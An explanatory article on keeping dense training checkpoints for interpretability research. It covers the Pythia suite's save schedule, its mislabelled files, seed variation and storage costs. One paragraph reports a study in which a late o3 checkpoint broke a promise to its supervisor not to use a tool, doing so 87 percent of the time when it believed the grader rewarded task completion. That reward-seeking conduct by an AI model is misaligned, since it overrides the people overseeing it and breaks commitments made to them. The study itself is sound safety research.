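# Frequent Training Checkpoints for Interpretability: What They Cost and What They Show About How Features Form

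## What a training checkpoint is and why researchers keep many

A training checkpoint is a copy of a neural network's state from one point in its training. Engineers save checkpoints so they can resume a run after a hardware failure. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, compare checkpoints from many points in a run to find out when and how the network's internal mechanisms formed.

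A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and fixed rules for combining those numbers with an input. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training improves them in many small updates. At each training step the model processes one batch of text, often hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, and the training program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. For a single token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The program averages this over the batch and works out the gradient, which shows for each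 weight how a small change would raise or lower the loss. Then it moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest form,

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the update and usually follows a schedule over the run. A run can take more than a hundred thousand steps, and normally only the last set of weights survives.

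### What a checkpoint contains

The smallest useful checkpoint contains only the model's weights. A researcher can use them to run the model as it was at that training step and examine it with any method that works on a finished model.

Continuing the training exactly requires more saved information. Most optimizers, the programs that apply the updates, keep running averages of past gradients and use them to scale each weight's update, instead of using the raw gradient as in the formula above. Restarting without those averages would make the run slightly different. The program also needs its place in the learning-rate schedule, the state of its random-number generator and its position in the training data, without which the model would repeat or skip some text. The recovery procedure in *SOLAR* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting the learning rate during pretraining, restores all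 of these, plus some bookkeeping for arithmetic at reduced precision. *SOLAR* tested the procedure by forcing the learning rate up to eight times its value and then rolling the run back. The restored run matched the reference run to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ and drew identical samples of text.

For recovery, only the latest full state matters. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes save frequency as a trade-off between the overhead of saving and the progress lost in an interruption. If a run crashes at step 50,400 and the last save was at step 50,000, the team loses 400 steps. The state from step 20,000 doesn't help them resume the run. *SOLAR* accordingly keeps only two checkpoints, which it renews every 1,000 updates.

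These priorities are reversed in research. Researchers may want to study the checkpoint from step 20,000, and they usually need only its weights. This saves a lot of storage, because the full training state is several times larger. Experiments that restart training from an old checkpoint do need the full state. A team that saves checkpoints only for recovery will have deleted most of the research material by the end of the run, so the team has to choose a save schedule before training starts.

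### Looking inside a checkpoint

Researchers study a checkpoint by running it on text and examining the intermediate results, because nobody can identify a mechanism just by looking at a file of weights. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. For example, each layer produces one for the word "bank" in "river bank". An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads carry information about the two names to the last word, where the model should predict "Mary" next.

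A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents something a person can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a direction researchers have found that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. Pushing the activations along that direction changes how often the model refuses. The survey defines features more broadly to include curved shapes, because some concepts do not fit a straight line. When nobody has named the features in advance, researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that reconstructs activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary.

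A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the standard example, one attention head passes along which token came before, and a second, called an induction head, uses this to continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the model predicts C.

To find out what information a model holds, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to intervene in the computation. One way is ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages over other prompts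 and checked whether the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" rose or fell. Another way is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different input. In the same study, they replaced the activation at the second "John" with the one from a sentence in which Alice gives the drink. If the prediction shifts, the activation at that position had a causal role.

### What many checkpoints make possible

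All of these methods work on a single model, but researchers can apply them to a series of checkpoints to find out when a mechanism formed. If it is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, it formed between them. The precision depends on the spacing, so if checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a change that takes 300 steps looks like a jump. The loss curve, which every training run records, is a poor substitute for checkpoints. Barez and colleagues explain that the total loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities change abruptly, because it averages over many abilities, and that most of these changes are too small to leave a visible bump.

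Dating changes also shows the order in which they happened. Zucchet and colleagues, whose work the survey summarises, found that attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, when the model's measured knowledge of facts was hardly improving, and that rapid improvement followed. Testing only the model's answers would have dated the important change too late. The order alone does not prove that the circuits caused the improvement, but it rules out the improvement having caused the circuits.

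Some mechanisms that form during training disappear before it ends. Singh and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on artificial sequences and found that the models first learned to work out answers from examples in the prompt. Later, while the loss was still falling, the models came to rely on answers stored in their weights. A researcher with only the final checkpoint would have had little reason to suspect the earlier strategy. Tigges and colleagues observed a milder version of the problem, in which an ability persists but the components behind it change. Barez and colleagues argue that this limits any claim about a model's internals, because an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another from the same run.

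Checkpoints can also connect a change to the training data. TracIn, a method from 2020, estimates how much a training example z affected the model's prediction on a test example z′ by adding up a term for each checkpoint:

influence(z, z′) ≈ Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)

Here wᵢ are the weights at checkpoint i, ηᵢ is the learning rate, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example. If the two gradients point the same way, an update on z also lowers the loss on z′, and the term is positive. Each checkpoint contributes its own term, so comparing the terms shows when in training the example mattered most. To link a change to the text the model had just been trained on, researchers also need a record of which data went into which step.

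Finally, a researcher can resume training from a checkpoint with one thing changed, which Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment. Frankle and colleagues restarted runs from different checkpoints, each time with different random noise. Forks from early checkpoints could end up in separate low-loss regions of weight space. Forks from later ones tended to reach solutions connected by a straight line in weight space along which the loss doesn't rise, so by then the noise no longer determined where the run would end. Achille and colleagues found that temporarily degrading the training data did permanent damage early in training but not later. Such experiments provide the strongest evidence that checkpoints offer, because the researcher changes the training instead of only observing it. They also require the most compute and storage.

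### Does a finished model need its history?

Most interpretability research studies the last checkpoint. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has generally prioritized describing the mechanisms of trained networks over explaining how and why those mechanisms form. Naomi Saphra, who works on training dynamics, called this habit "interpretability creationism" in her 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. She argued that biologists cannot make sense of many traits without evolution, and that researchers who ignore training are likely to tell appealing stories about structures whose origin they do not know.

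She argues that researchers can establish little from a finished model alone. If they find an attention pattern that follows the grammar of a sentence, they still don't know whether the model uses it. Interventions help, but they may target only certain kinds of behaviour, and small changes to individual units can miss interactions between features. Interventions also put the network into conditions it never encountered in training, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the pattern. The training history suggests further possibilities. The pattern could be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a use. It could also have been a precondition for something that developed later.

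Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which her coauthors trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently to new data. The runs might have become trapped in different regions of the loss surface, or one cluster might have been an earlier stage that every run would eventually leave. The final models were consistent with both explanations. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models at the centre of a cluster became more closely connected to it as training continued, so some runs did get trapped, although others moved to the better cluster.

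Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a more recent version of the argument in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, which Saphra coauthored. Their best example concerns selective neurons, which each respond to one class of input and so looked like a promising way to understand a network. Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons harmed performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later explained that they did so because they were left over from early training. The training history explained a harm that researchers had already found, so the example supports a fairly modest form of Saphra's claim.

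In *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*, part of a series of posts that began in December 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda finds training dynamics fascinating but does not think them necessary for understanding the mechanisms of a fully trained system. He argues that models are confusing enough without adding a time dimension, and that researchers should understand the final model well before they look at how it got there. The philosophical literature gives this position some support. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a mechanistic explanation without referring to the system's past, as an account of its parts, their causal interactions and their organisation, which researchers test by altering the parts piece by piece. The biologist Niko Tinbergen likewise treated the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour and its development as separate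 questions, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies this scheme to AI.

The two sides are closer than the word "creationism" suggests. Saphra grants that causal claims need interventions and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of some property, need no training history. Nanda makes an exception in case models turn out to be full of "vestigial organs", which is an empirical question. The reply seems right about what a circuit does in a given model, because a researcher can describe the circuit and test it by ablation without any earlier checkpoints. But Barez and colleagues explain a limit of ablation. Removing a component from the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that the model gained the ability because the component formed. To show that, researchers have to observe the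 formation itself or, better, interfere with it.

Researchers often work in the order Nanda recommends. They typically analyze the finished mechanism, use that analysis to define a measure of how far the mechanism has developed, and then compute that measure on earlier checkpoints.

### Checkpoints after pretraining

The same comparison works in later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated one, scores the model's outputs, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one such run, without safety training, to see whether the model was learning to do what it believed its grader rewarded. They trained copies of an early and a late version on invented documents. In one set, the grader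 rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if the documents had the grader rewarding completion, and 9 percent if they had it rewarding honesty. The early version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time. The experiment covers a single run and measured behaviour, not circuits. But comparing the two versions showed that much of the model's sensitivity to its grader had developed during the run, which the late version alone could not have shown. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for this sensitivity during training.

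## The Pythia models and the training steps they saved

The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family of language models so that researchers could study how models change during training. Such work needs public models in a wide range of sizes, public training data, a known training order for that data, and checkpoints from throughout training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the existing model families in *Pythia* and found none that offered all four. GPT-2 and T5 came with final weights only. For the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family, OPT offered two, BLOOM eight and GPT-Neo thirty, while Pythia has 154 for every model.

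### The same text in the same order

The original Pythia suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights). EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. In November 2023 it added models of 14 and 31 million parameters. Alignment researchers had requested these models so they could study how sparse autoencoders scale, according to a 2025 copy of the project's README on ecosyste.ms.

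All models trained on the same version of the Pile read the same text in the same order. At each training step a model processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and every run lasted 143,000 steps:

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step

143,000 × 2,097,152 = 299,892,736,000 tokens per run

By step 5,000, the 70M and 12B models have both been trained on the same 10.5 billion tokens. If the larger model has an ability at that step that the smaller one lacks, the training data can't be the reason.

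To get this uniformity, EleutherAI made choices that it would not have made for performance alone. Its batches were four to eight times the usual size for models under a billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues found that these batches did not harm the training of small models, contrary to the common view, and the models did about as well as OPT models of the same size. The suite isn't perfectly uniform, because the 1B model uses a different 16-bit number format from the rest. According to the README, its loss spiked late in training with the standard format, and the team could not fix the problem.

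The two versions of the Pile also differ in length. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, and training ended before using all of them. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion, so models trained on it began a second pass near step 98,700 and got about halfway through. Researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after that step to see what changes in a model when its training data repeats. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass hurt benchmark performance.

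EleutherAI also published the tokenized data and a script that rebuilds the contents of every batch, so a researcher who sees a change between two checkpoints can look up the data the model was trained on in between. Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether a passage's position in training affects how likely the model is to memorize it, and found that it does not. In another experiment, they applied the forked-run method to data by retraining the last 7 percent of a run, and then the last 21 percent, on text in which they had made most pronouns feminine. Gender bias fell on the benchmark they were targeting.

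The third Pythia case study depended most directly on the checkpoints. After step 65,000, about 45 percent of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose key terms were more common in the training data. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and smaller models mostly never developed it.

### How the schedule changed

The current schedule saves the initial weights (step 0), then steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and then every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000, for a total of 154 checkpoints.

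EleutherAI's first release had only the evenly spaced checkpoints. The changelog in EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* model card, which also documents the wider suite, lists that release's problems. Three sizes had used batches of about four million tokens instead of two million, and the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its starting value in most models but to zero in the two largest. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite, published the new version on 3 April 2023 and kept the old models available as "v0". Benchmark scores did not change. The addition of step 0 and the ten early checkpoints was more important for research on training, because the earliest v0 weights were saved after 2.1 billion tokens of training.

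*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), published by the AI safety company Conjecture six weeks before the new release, tracked the distribution of Pythia's weights through the evenly spaced checkpoints, of which it counted 142. The weights started out in a Gaussian bell curve. At around step 20,000, the distribution in the matrices that attention heads use to select and read earlier tokens shifted to one with a sharper peak and heavier tails. This change was easy to follow because some twenty checkpoints came before it and more than a hundred after, but even spacing can miss other changes.

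In the MLP layers, which process each token separately, the same kind of shift took place within the first few thousand steps, so only a handful of checkpoints covered it. Conjecture found an even faster change in these layers' singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. The values came to follow a power law "during the first checkpoint", an interval of 1,000 steps, and then hardly changed for the rest of training. It is unclear whether this happened before or after the model organized its token embeddings, which also happened very early. Conjecture suggested, plausibly, that the change coincided with the first steep drop in loss, but v0 contained no weights from inside the interval to test this.

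### Why the spacing is logarithmic first and linear later

Models change fastest at the start of training. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured when Pythia models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". The probabilities began to move by about 100 million tokens (roughly step 48) and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens (roughly steps 480 to 4,800). The first v0 checkpoint comes long after this onset, but the current suite has six trained checkpoints before step 48, enough to show a flat stretch before the rise.

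Saving every step up to 1,000 would cover this period completely, but it would take a thousand checkpoints for 0.7 percent of the run. Doubling covers it with ten. To compare the two kinds of spacing, suppose a change occurs somewhere between two neighbouring checkpoints at steps a and b. The uncertainty about its date, relative to how far training has come, is

(b − a) / a

With doubling, b = 2a, so the ratio (b − a)/a is always 1. A researcher can tell whether a change happened around step 20 or step 200, but not whether it happened at step 20 or step 25. This suits a period when nobody knows beforehand whether a change will take ten steps or five hundred. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the ratio is 1,000/a, which is 1 at step 1,000, 0.1 at step 10,000 and 0.01 at step 100,000. Even spacing is finer than doubling after step 1,000, which is where EleutherAI switched.

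If Pythia's checkpoint schedule had kept doubling, it would have needed only eight more checkpoints, the last two at steps 65,536 and 131,072. There would have been no checkpoints between those two steps, a gap covering almost half of the run. Researchers could then have placed the term-frequency effect that appears after step 65,000 only somewhere within those 65,536 steps.

The combined schedule is still sparse in places. It has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, while the model reads about a billion tokens. In relative terms this gap is no wider than the earlier ones, but several things happen around that time. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that models begin to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, a range with checkpoints only at 128, 256, 512 and 1,000. They also cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which a variety of circuits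 appear in Pythia models between roughly steps 1,000 and 5,000. That range has five checkpoints, and induction heads are expected to form between the first two.

### Other save schedules

Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model, fewer than the 600 in each of the ten GPT-2 training runs that Karamcheti and colleagues published in 2021. Van der Wal and colleagues point out this earlier release, which Biderman and colleagues overlooked when they wrote that Pythia offered far more checkpoints per model than any other public suite. The GPT-2 runs covered only two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters. Pythia's advantages are that it covers a wider range of sizes and that the order of its training data can be reconstructed.

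According to its README, Pythia inspired later projects including LLM360's Amber and K2-65B, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Zyphra's BlackMamba. A project can release many checkpoints but no early ones. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues studied the 7B model of OLMo 3, which trained on 5.9 trillion tokens. They could follow how it settled on correct word forms but not how it started to learn them, because the developers had released no checkpoints from around when that learning began. Conjecture also lacked early checkpoints when working with Pythia v0.

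Checkpoints every 1,000 steps were too far apart for the change Dahiya and Blondin were studying in their work on name copying. This led to *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, released in 2026, a new 10,000-step run of the 160M model with more frequent checkpoints. The table compares its schedule with the Pythia schedules.

| Release | First step saved after initialization | Tokens read by then | Spacing after that |
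|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia v0, most sizes | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | every 1,000 steps |
| Pythia v0, 160M, 410M and 1.4B | 500 | 2.1 billion | every 500 steps |
| Pythia since April 2023, and PolyPythias | 1 | 2.1 million | doubling up to 512, then every 1,000 from step 1,000 |
| Pythia-160M retrained (seed 42) | 10 | about 20 million | every 10 steps up to 100, then every 50 up to 3,000 |

The dense run starts saving checkpoints later than the current Pythia schedule and has none for steps 1 to 9, but between steps 1,000 and 3,000 it saves them twenty times as often.

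### Ten runs instead of one

All of these dates are also uncertain because a change at step 3,000, for example, might be typical of models of that size or an accident of one run. To find out, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M) for EleutherAI's PolyPythias, using the original save schedule. The 45 new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints and brought the total to ten runs per size.

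A run's seed determined both its initial weights and its data order. The training program shuffles documents before it packs them into sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences as well as their order. If two runs with different seeds give different results, the cause could be either the weights or the data. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, a model card for one of the new runs, describes six extra 160M runs that separate the two. Three vary only the data order, and three vary only the initial weights.

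Overall progress was very similar across seeds. Accuracy improved most after step 1,000, and runs of the same size mostly ended with similar accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities, from the activations. The probes improved from about step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000 for most tasks, with similar curves across seeds and sizes. A single run is therefore a fair guide to when these broad phases occur.

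It is a much poorer guide to what a particular model will answer. To compare individual answers, the study used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Agreement with the original run peaked at a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25 percent, as with four equally likely options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions and differ on the rest, which can happen even when their accuracy is nearly equal.

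The saved checkpoints could date that fall more precisely. To save computation, van der Wal and colleagues ran the benchmarks on only 27 of the 154 checkpoints. They place the end of the fall around step 10,000, but after step 1,000 the next checkpoints they tested were at steps 3,000 and 13,000.

Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model were the only outliers. The study compared each run's final accuracy on four benchmarks with the average for that model size and looked for differences of more than two standard deviations. The study acknowledges that this method is rough, but other approaches gave the same two runs. They were also the only runs with loss spikes during training. Researchers who used one of them for interpretability work could easily mistake the effects of an unstable run for a normal stage of development.

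### When the labels are wrong

Research on checkpoints also depends on each file matching its name, and several of Pythia's did not. The mildest problem is in v0. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, which used the larger batches, trained for 71,500 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500. EleutherAI doubled the step numbers in their file names to match the other sizes. For these models, the checkpoint labelled "step1000" therefore comes from step 500, although by then they had trained on as much text as the others had at step 1,000.

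This labeling is convenient for comparing models by the amount of text they have read, but misleading for counting updates. Conjecture included these three sizes in its study under their old names, and reported that the attention weights shifted at around step 20,000 in every size. For these three, that would be update 10,000, so the shift followed the amount of text more closely than the number of updates. Conjecture also saw other measurements change around the twentieth checkpoint, and wondered whether the learning rate had finished warming up by then. Checking that guess against the training settings would require the actual update numbers.

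A more serious error affected the two smallest models, 14M and 31M. The 2025 README lists them as trained on the standard Pile, with deduplicated versions planned for later, but according to Pythia Paths, a website about the suite, the files under both names came from training on the deduplicated Pile. EleutherAI reportedly corrected this in late February 2026 by moving the old files to new repositories with "deduped" in their names and uploading models trained on the standard Pile under the original names.

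EleutherAI's pages support the first part of this account. The card for the 14M-deduped model lists the deduplicated Pile as its training data. *PolyPythias*, EleutherAI's official list of models in the seed study, gives the deduplicated models as the original 14M and 31M runs, but the standard models for the three larger sizes. The replacement is less certain. *pythia-14m*, a listing by the software company DEV.co, gives the repository's last update as 27 February 2026, which fits the reported date. But according to EleutherAI's card, no version of the 14M model was trained on the standard Pile. The card may be out of date, but until EleutherAI resolves the contradiction, researchers should check which version of the Pile was used to train a given 14M file.

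The mix-up affects some of the PolyPythias results. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each of the nine new runs at a given size with the original run. The new runs all used the standard Pile, so at 14M and 31M the comparisons involved different training data as well as a different seed. The mix-up probably had little effect on the accuracy results, since the original is only one run in ten and Biderman and colleagues had found no clear benefit from deduplication. The larger sizes, including the two outliers, are unaffected.

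The 2.8B models have had worse problems. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated post by an independent researcher, reports corrupt files in three successive repositories for the model trained on the standard Pile. In the most recent repository, the contents depended on the file format. In two formats every checkpoint was the same, so the model would have seemed not to change during training. In another, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step. That error is harder to notice because the checkpoints still show a model developing normally. Comparing checksums within and between repositories would reveal both errors. EleutherAI has begun to repair the files.

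Checksums can't show which data a model learned from, and the same post gives reasons to doubt that the 2.8B model labelled as deduplicated was trained on the deduplicated Pile. Its author restarted training from the published step 0, once on each version of the Pile, and compared the resulting weights with the published ones. In the best setup, training on the standard Pile gave closer weights, at a distance of 2.36, compared with 2.63 for the deduplicated Pile. In a control experiment with the 70M deduplicated model, training on the deduplicated Pile gave closer weights, as expected.

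The gap is small, and changing how the work was divided among the GPUs moved the distance from 2.36 to 3.75, far more than changing the data did. But the standard Pile was the better match in every setup that tested both datasets, and the author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". If the conclusion is right, both 2.8B models were trained on the standard Pile, and comparing them can't show the effect of removing duplicates.

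## What it costs to store and move one run's checkpoints

Every Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, but the archive for the 12B model is about 170 times as large as the one for the 70M model. The size of an archive is

parameters × bytes per parameter × number of checkpoints

The model and the save schedule determine two of these numbers. The bytes per parameter depend on what researchers want to do with the checkpoints.

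### Two bytes or fourteen

Most language models run with 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each. A checkpoint for studying the model needs almost no other data, so one for a model with a billion parameters takes 2 GB.

Saving enough to resume training takes about 14 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for the 16-bit weights alone. Part of the difference comes from rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If a weight is 1 and the optimizer adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1 and the update is lost. Training programs therefore usually keep a second copy of the weights as 32-bit numbers, apply the updates to that copy and round it to get the 16-bit weights.

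The rest comes from the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m(t) = β₁ · m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g(t)

v(t) = β₂ · v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g(t)²

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · m(t) / (√v(t) + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages early in training, when they are still close to their starting value of zero.) Dividing by √v gives each weight an update suited to the usual size of its own gradient. Both averages are normally 32-bit numbers, so the full count per parameter is

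2 (16-bit weight) + 4 (32-bit weight) + 4 (m) + 4 (v) = 14 bytes

A program can leave out the 16-bit copy of the weights and rebuild it by rounding the 32-bit copy, which reduces the total to 12 bytes per parameter. The other data needed to resume a run takes up almost no space.

For Pythia-6.9B, one set of 16-bit weights takes 13.8 GB, and the run's 154 checkpoints take 2.1 TB. With the optimizer state, each checkpoint grows to 96.6 GB and the archive to 14.9 TB. A 70B model saved on the same schedule would need 140 GB per checkpoint and 21.6 TB in all, or 980 GB and about 151 TB with the optimizer state.

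Checkpoints of small models take so little space that their number hardly matters. The 45 extra runs in PolyPythias have about 7,000 checkpoints, which come to roughly 1.9 TB of 16-bit weights, less than the single 6.9B run. The retrained 160M model has 68 checkpoints from its first 3,000 steps, which take about 22 GB. Saving every one of the first 1,000 steps would take 320 GB for a 160M model and 140 TB for a 70B model.

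### Monthly bills

Hugging Face, which hosts Pythia and many other open models, charges a base price of $12 per terabyte per month for extra public storage and $18 for private storage, according to its *Storage limits* page.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) charges $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 TB in the standard class of S3, its general storage service, in the US East region. Jon Toor of Cloudian, a company that sells storage, puts the next tier at $0.022. AWS counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 percent more than a billion, so the bill is slightly smaller than it would be if calculated in decimal gigabytes.

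AWS also charges for sending data out. According to its *Amazon S3* price page, uploads from the internet and the first 100 GB a customer sends out each month are free. After that, the price is $0.09 per gigabyte, falling to $0.085 beyond 10 TB and $0.07 beyond 50 TB.

The table applies these prices to the four archives, leaving out Hugging Face's volume discounts and the storage included in its subscriptions. The last column is the charge for sending the whole archive out of AWS once, within one month.

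| 154 checkpoints of | Size | Hugging Face, public, per month | Hugging Face, private, per month | S3 Standard, per month | One download from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, weights | 2.1 TB | $26 | $38 | $46 | $169 |
| Pythia-6.9B, full state | 14.9 TB | $179 | $268 | $319 | $1,220 |
| 70B model, weights | 21.6 TB | $259 | $388 | $462 | $1,749 |
| 70B model, full state | 151 TB | $1,811 | $2,717 | $3,143 | $10,649 |

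Actual Hugging Face bills rise in larger steps because the company sells public storage in blocks of 1 to 50 TB and, according to Hugging Face's *Billing*, rounds private storage up to whole terabytes. The individual PRO subscription includes up to 10 TB of public storage, enough for the 6.9B weights but not for the 70B weights. An Enterprise subscription starts at 200 TB, enough for any archive in the table. For private storage above 50 TB, the price falls to $16, which would cut the largest private bill to about $2,400.

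On AWS, downloads can cost more than storage. Sending the 70B weights to one outside group costs nearly as much as storing them for four months, and the owner pays again for each further group. The owner can avoid this by turning on Requester Pays, which bills the downloader instead (*Amazon S3 FAQs*). AWS charges nothing for transfers between S3 and its own computers in the same region, so a researcher can also rent GPUs there, run the analysis and download only the results. Hugging Face lists no charge per gigabyte downloaded, which makes it simpler for an archive that many people will use.

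AWS has a much cheaper storage class, Glacier Deep Archive, for files that nobody needs soon. It costs about $1 per terabyte per month, so even the full 70B training states would cost about $140 a month. However, AWS charges for at least 180 days of storage, and anyone who wants the files must first restore them, paying for both the retrieval and a temporary copy at the standard rate. Deep Archive therefore suits optimizer states that a team might want for a later forked run, but not weights that researchers compare every week.

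### Have prices moved in 2026?

Cloud prices have risen, though more for computing than for the storage priced here. Alibaba Cloud raised its prices for AI computing and storage by up to 34 percent from 18 April, according to *Cloud computing's inflation era begins as Alibaba, AWS, and GCP hike prices* (2026). AWS had by then raised GPU-related prices by 15 percent, and The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* covers a further increase in June. Both AWS increases were for GPUs, not S3, but they still affect checkpoint research because researchers avoid the download charge by renting GPUs next to the archive.

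Two of the cheaper storage companies, Wasabi and Backblaze, are raising prices in 2026, according to Akave's *The Storage Squeeze*, although Akave competes with them and has a reason to publicize the increases. The post attributes the increases to AI's demand for memory, which has raised the price of the chips in solid-state drives.

Buying disks is not easy either. Glenn Lockwood, a storage specialist, quotes Western Digital's chief executive as saying that the company was "pretty much sold out for calendar year 2026". According to 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive and Harder*, academics and archivists are struggling to find drives or paying far more for them than usual. A university group that had planned to keep 20 TB of checkpoints on its own drives may now find the monthly fee more attractive.

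### How a save interrupts training

During training, the weights are in the memory of the accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic). A checkpoint usually goes from there to host memory (the ordinary memory of the computers containing the accelerators), then to a local disk, then to remote storage, where it survives if the machine fails. Some systems skip the local disk. Each stage tends to be slower than the one before.

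A blocking save stops training until the checkpoint has reached storage. An asynchronous save stops training only while the program copies the weights to host memory. Training then continues while a background process writes the copy to disk or sends it over the network. Without this pause, the next update would change the weights during the copy, and the saved file would mix two training steps.

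In Google's checkpointing library Orbax, each machine writes its own part of a large model, and one machine then merges the indexes so that the parts can be read as a whole (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026). The checkpoint stays marked as unfinished until everything has arrived, so a crash during a save can't leave a partial file that looks complete.

The tests covered 20 saves of each of three Llama models, with Orbax and with the equivalent tool from PyTorch, another widely used library for training neural networks. For the 70B model, training stopped for a median of 9 seconds per save with Orbax and 5 with PyTorch. Writing the checkpoint in the background took 105 seconds with Orbax and 211 with PyTorch. If training had to wait for the whole Orbax save, 154 checkpoints would stop it for almost five hours in total, compared with about 23 minutes when saving asynchronously.

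These times are probably too short for a full training state. The test used 16 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total, less than the 980 GB that a 70B model needs with Adam. The saves also ran while no training was using the machines. The amount of data is about right, though, for a research archive of 16-bit weights.

Asynchronous saving can still slow training down. When engineers at PyTorch and Google tested it on Llama 3 405B with 432 GPUs, each save at first delayed training by 18.5 seconds. Much of the delay came from recomputing at every save which machine should write what. Reusing the first plan cut the delay to 5.5 seconds. The background writing also took processor time from the training program. Moving it to a separate process and copying to host memory faster cut the delay to 1.5 seconds. The complete save still took over two minutes. Writing to local disks instead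 of remote storage reduced that to 47 seconds but raised the training delay to 2.3 seconds.

Smaller teams often have slower equipment. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports on runs with one or a few GPUs. In one run, on a model with 30 billion parameters, a training step normally took about 735 seconds but took 965 when it included a save, a delay of about 230 seconds, or 31 percent of a normal step. Verma also describes the save as a 770-second pause, which is hard to reconcile with the shorter delay, so the difference between the two step times is the safer figure.

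At that rate, saving after every step would make the run almost a third longer, while saving after every hundredth step would add 0.3 percent. Steps in reinforcement learning are unusually long because the model must generate answers before they can be graded. In pretraining, where a step may take ten seconds, a 230-second delay would take as long as 23 steps.

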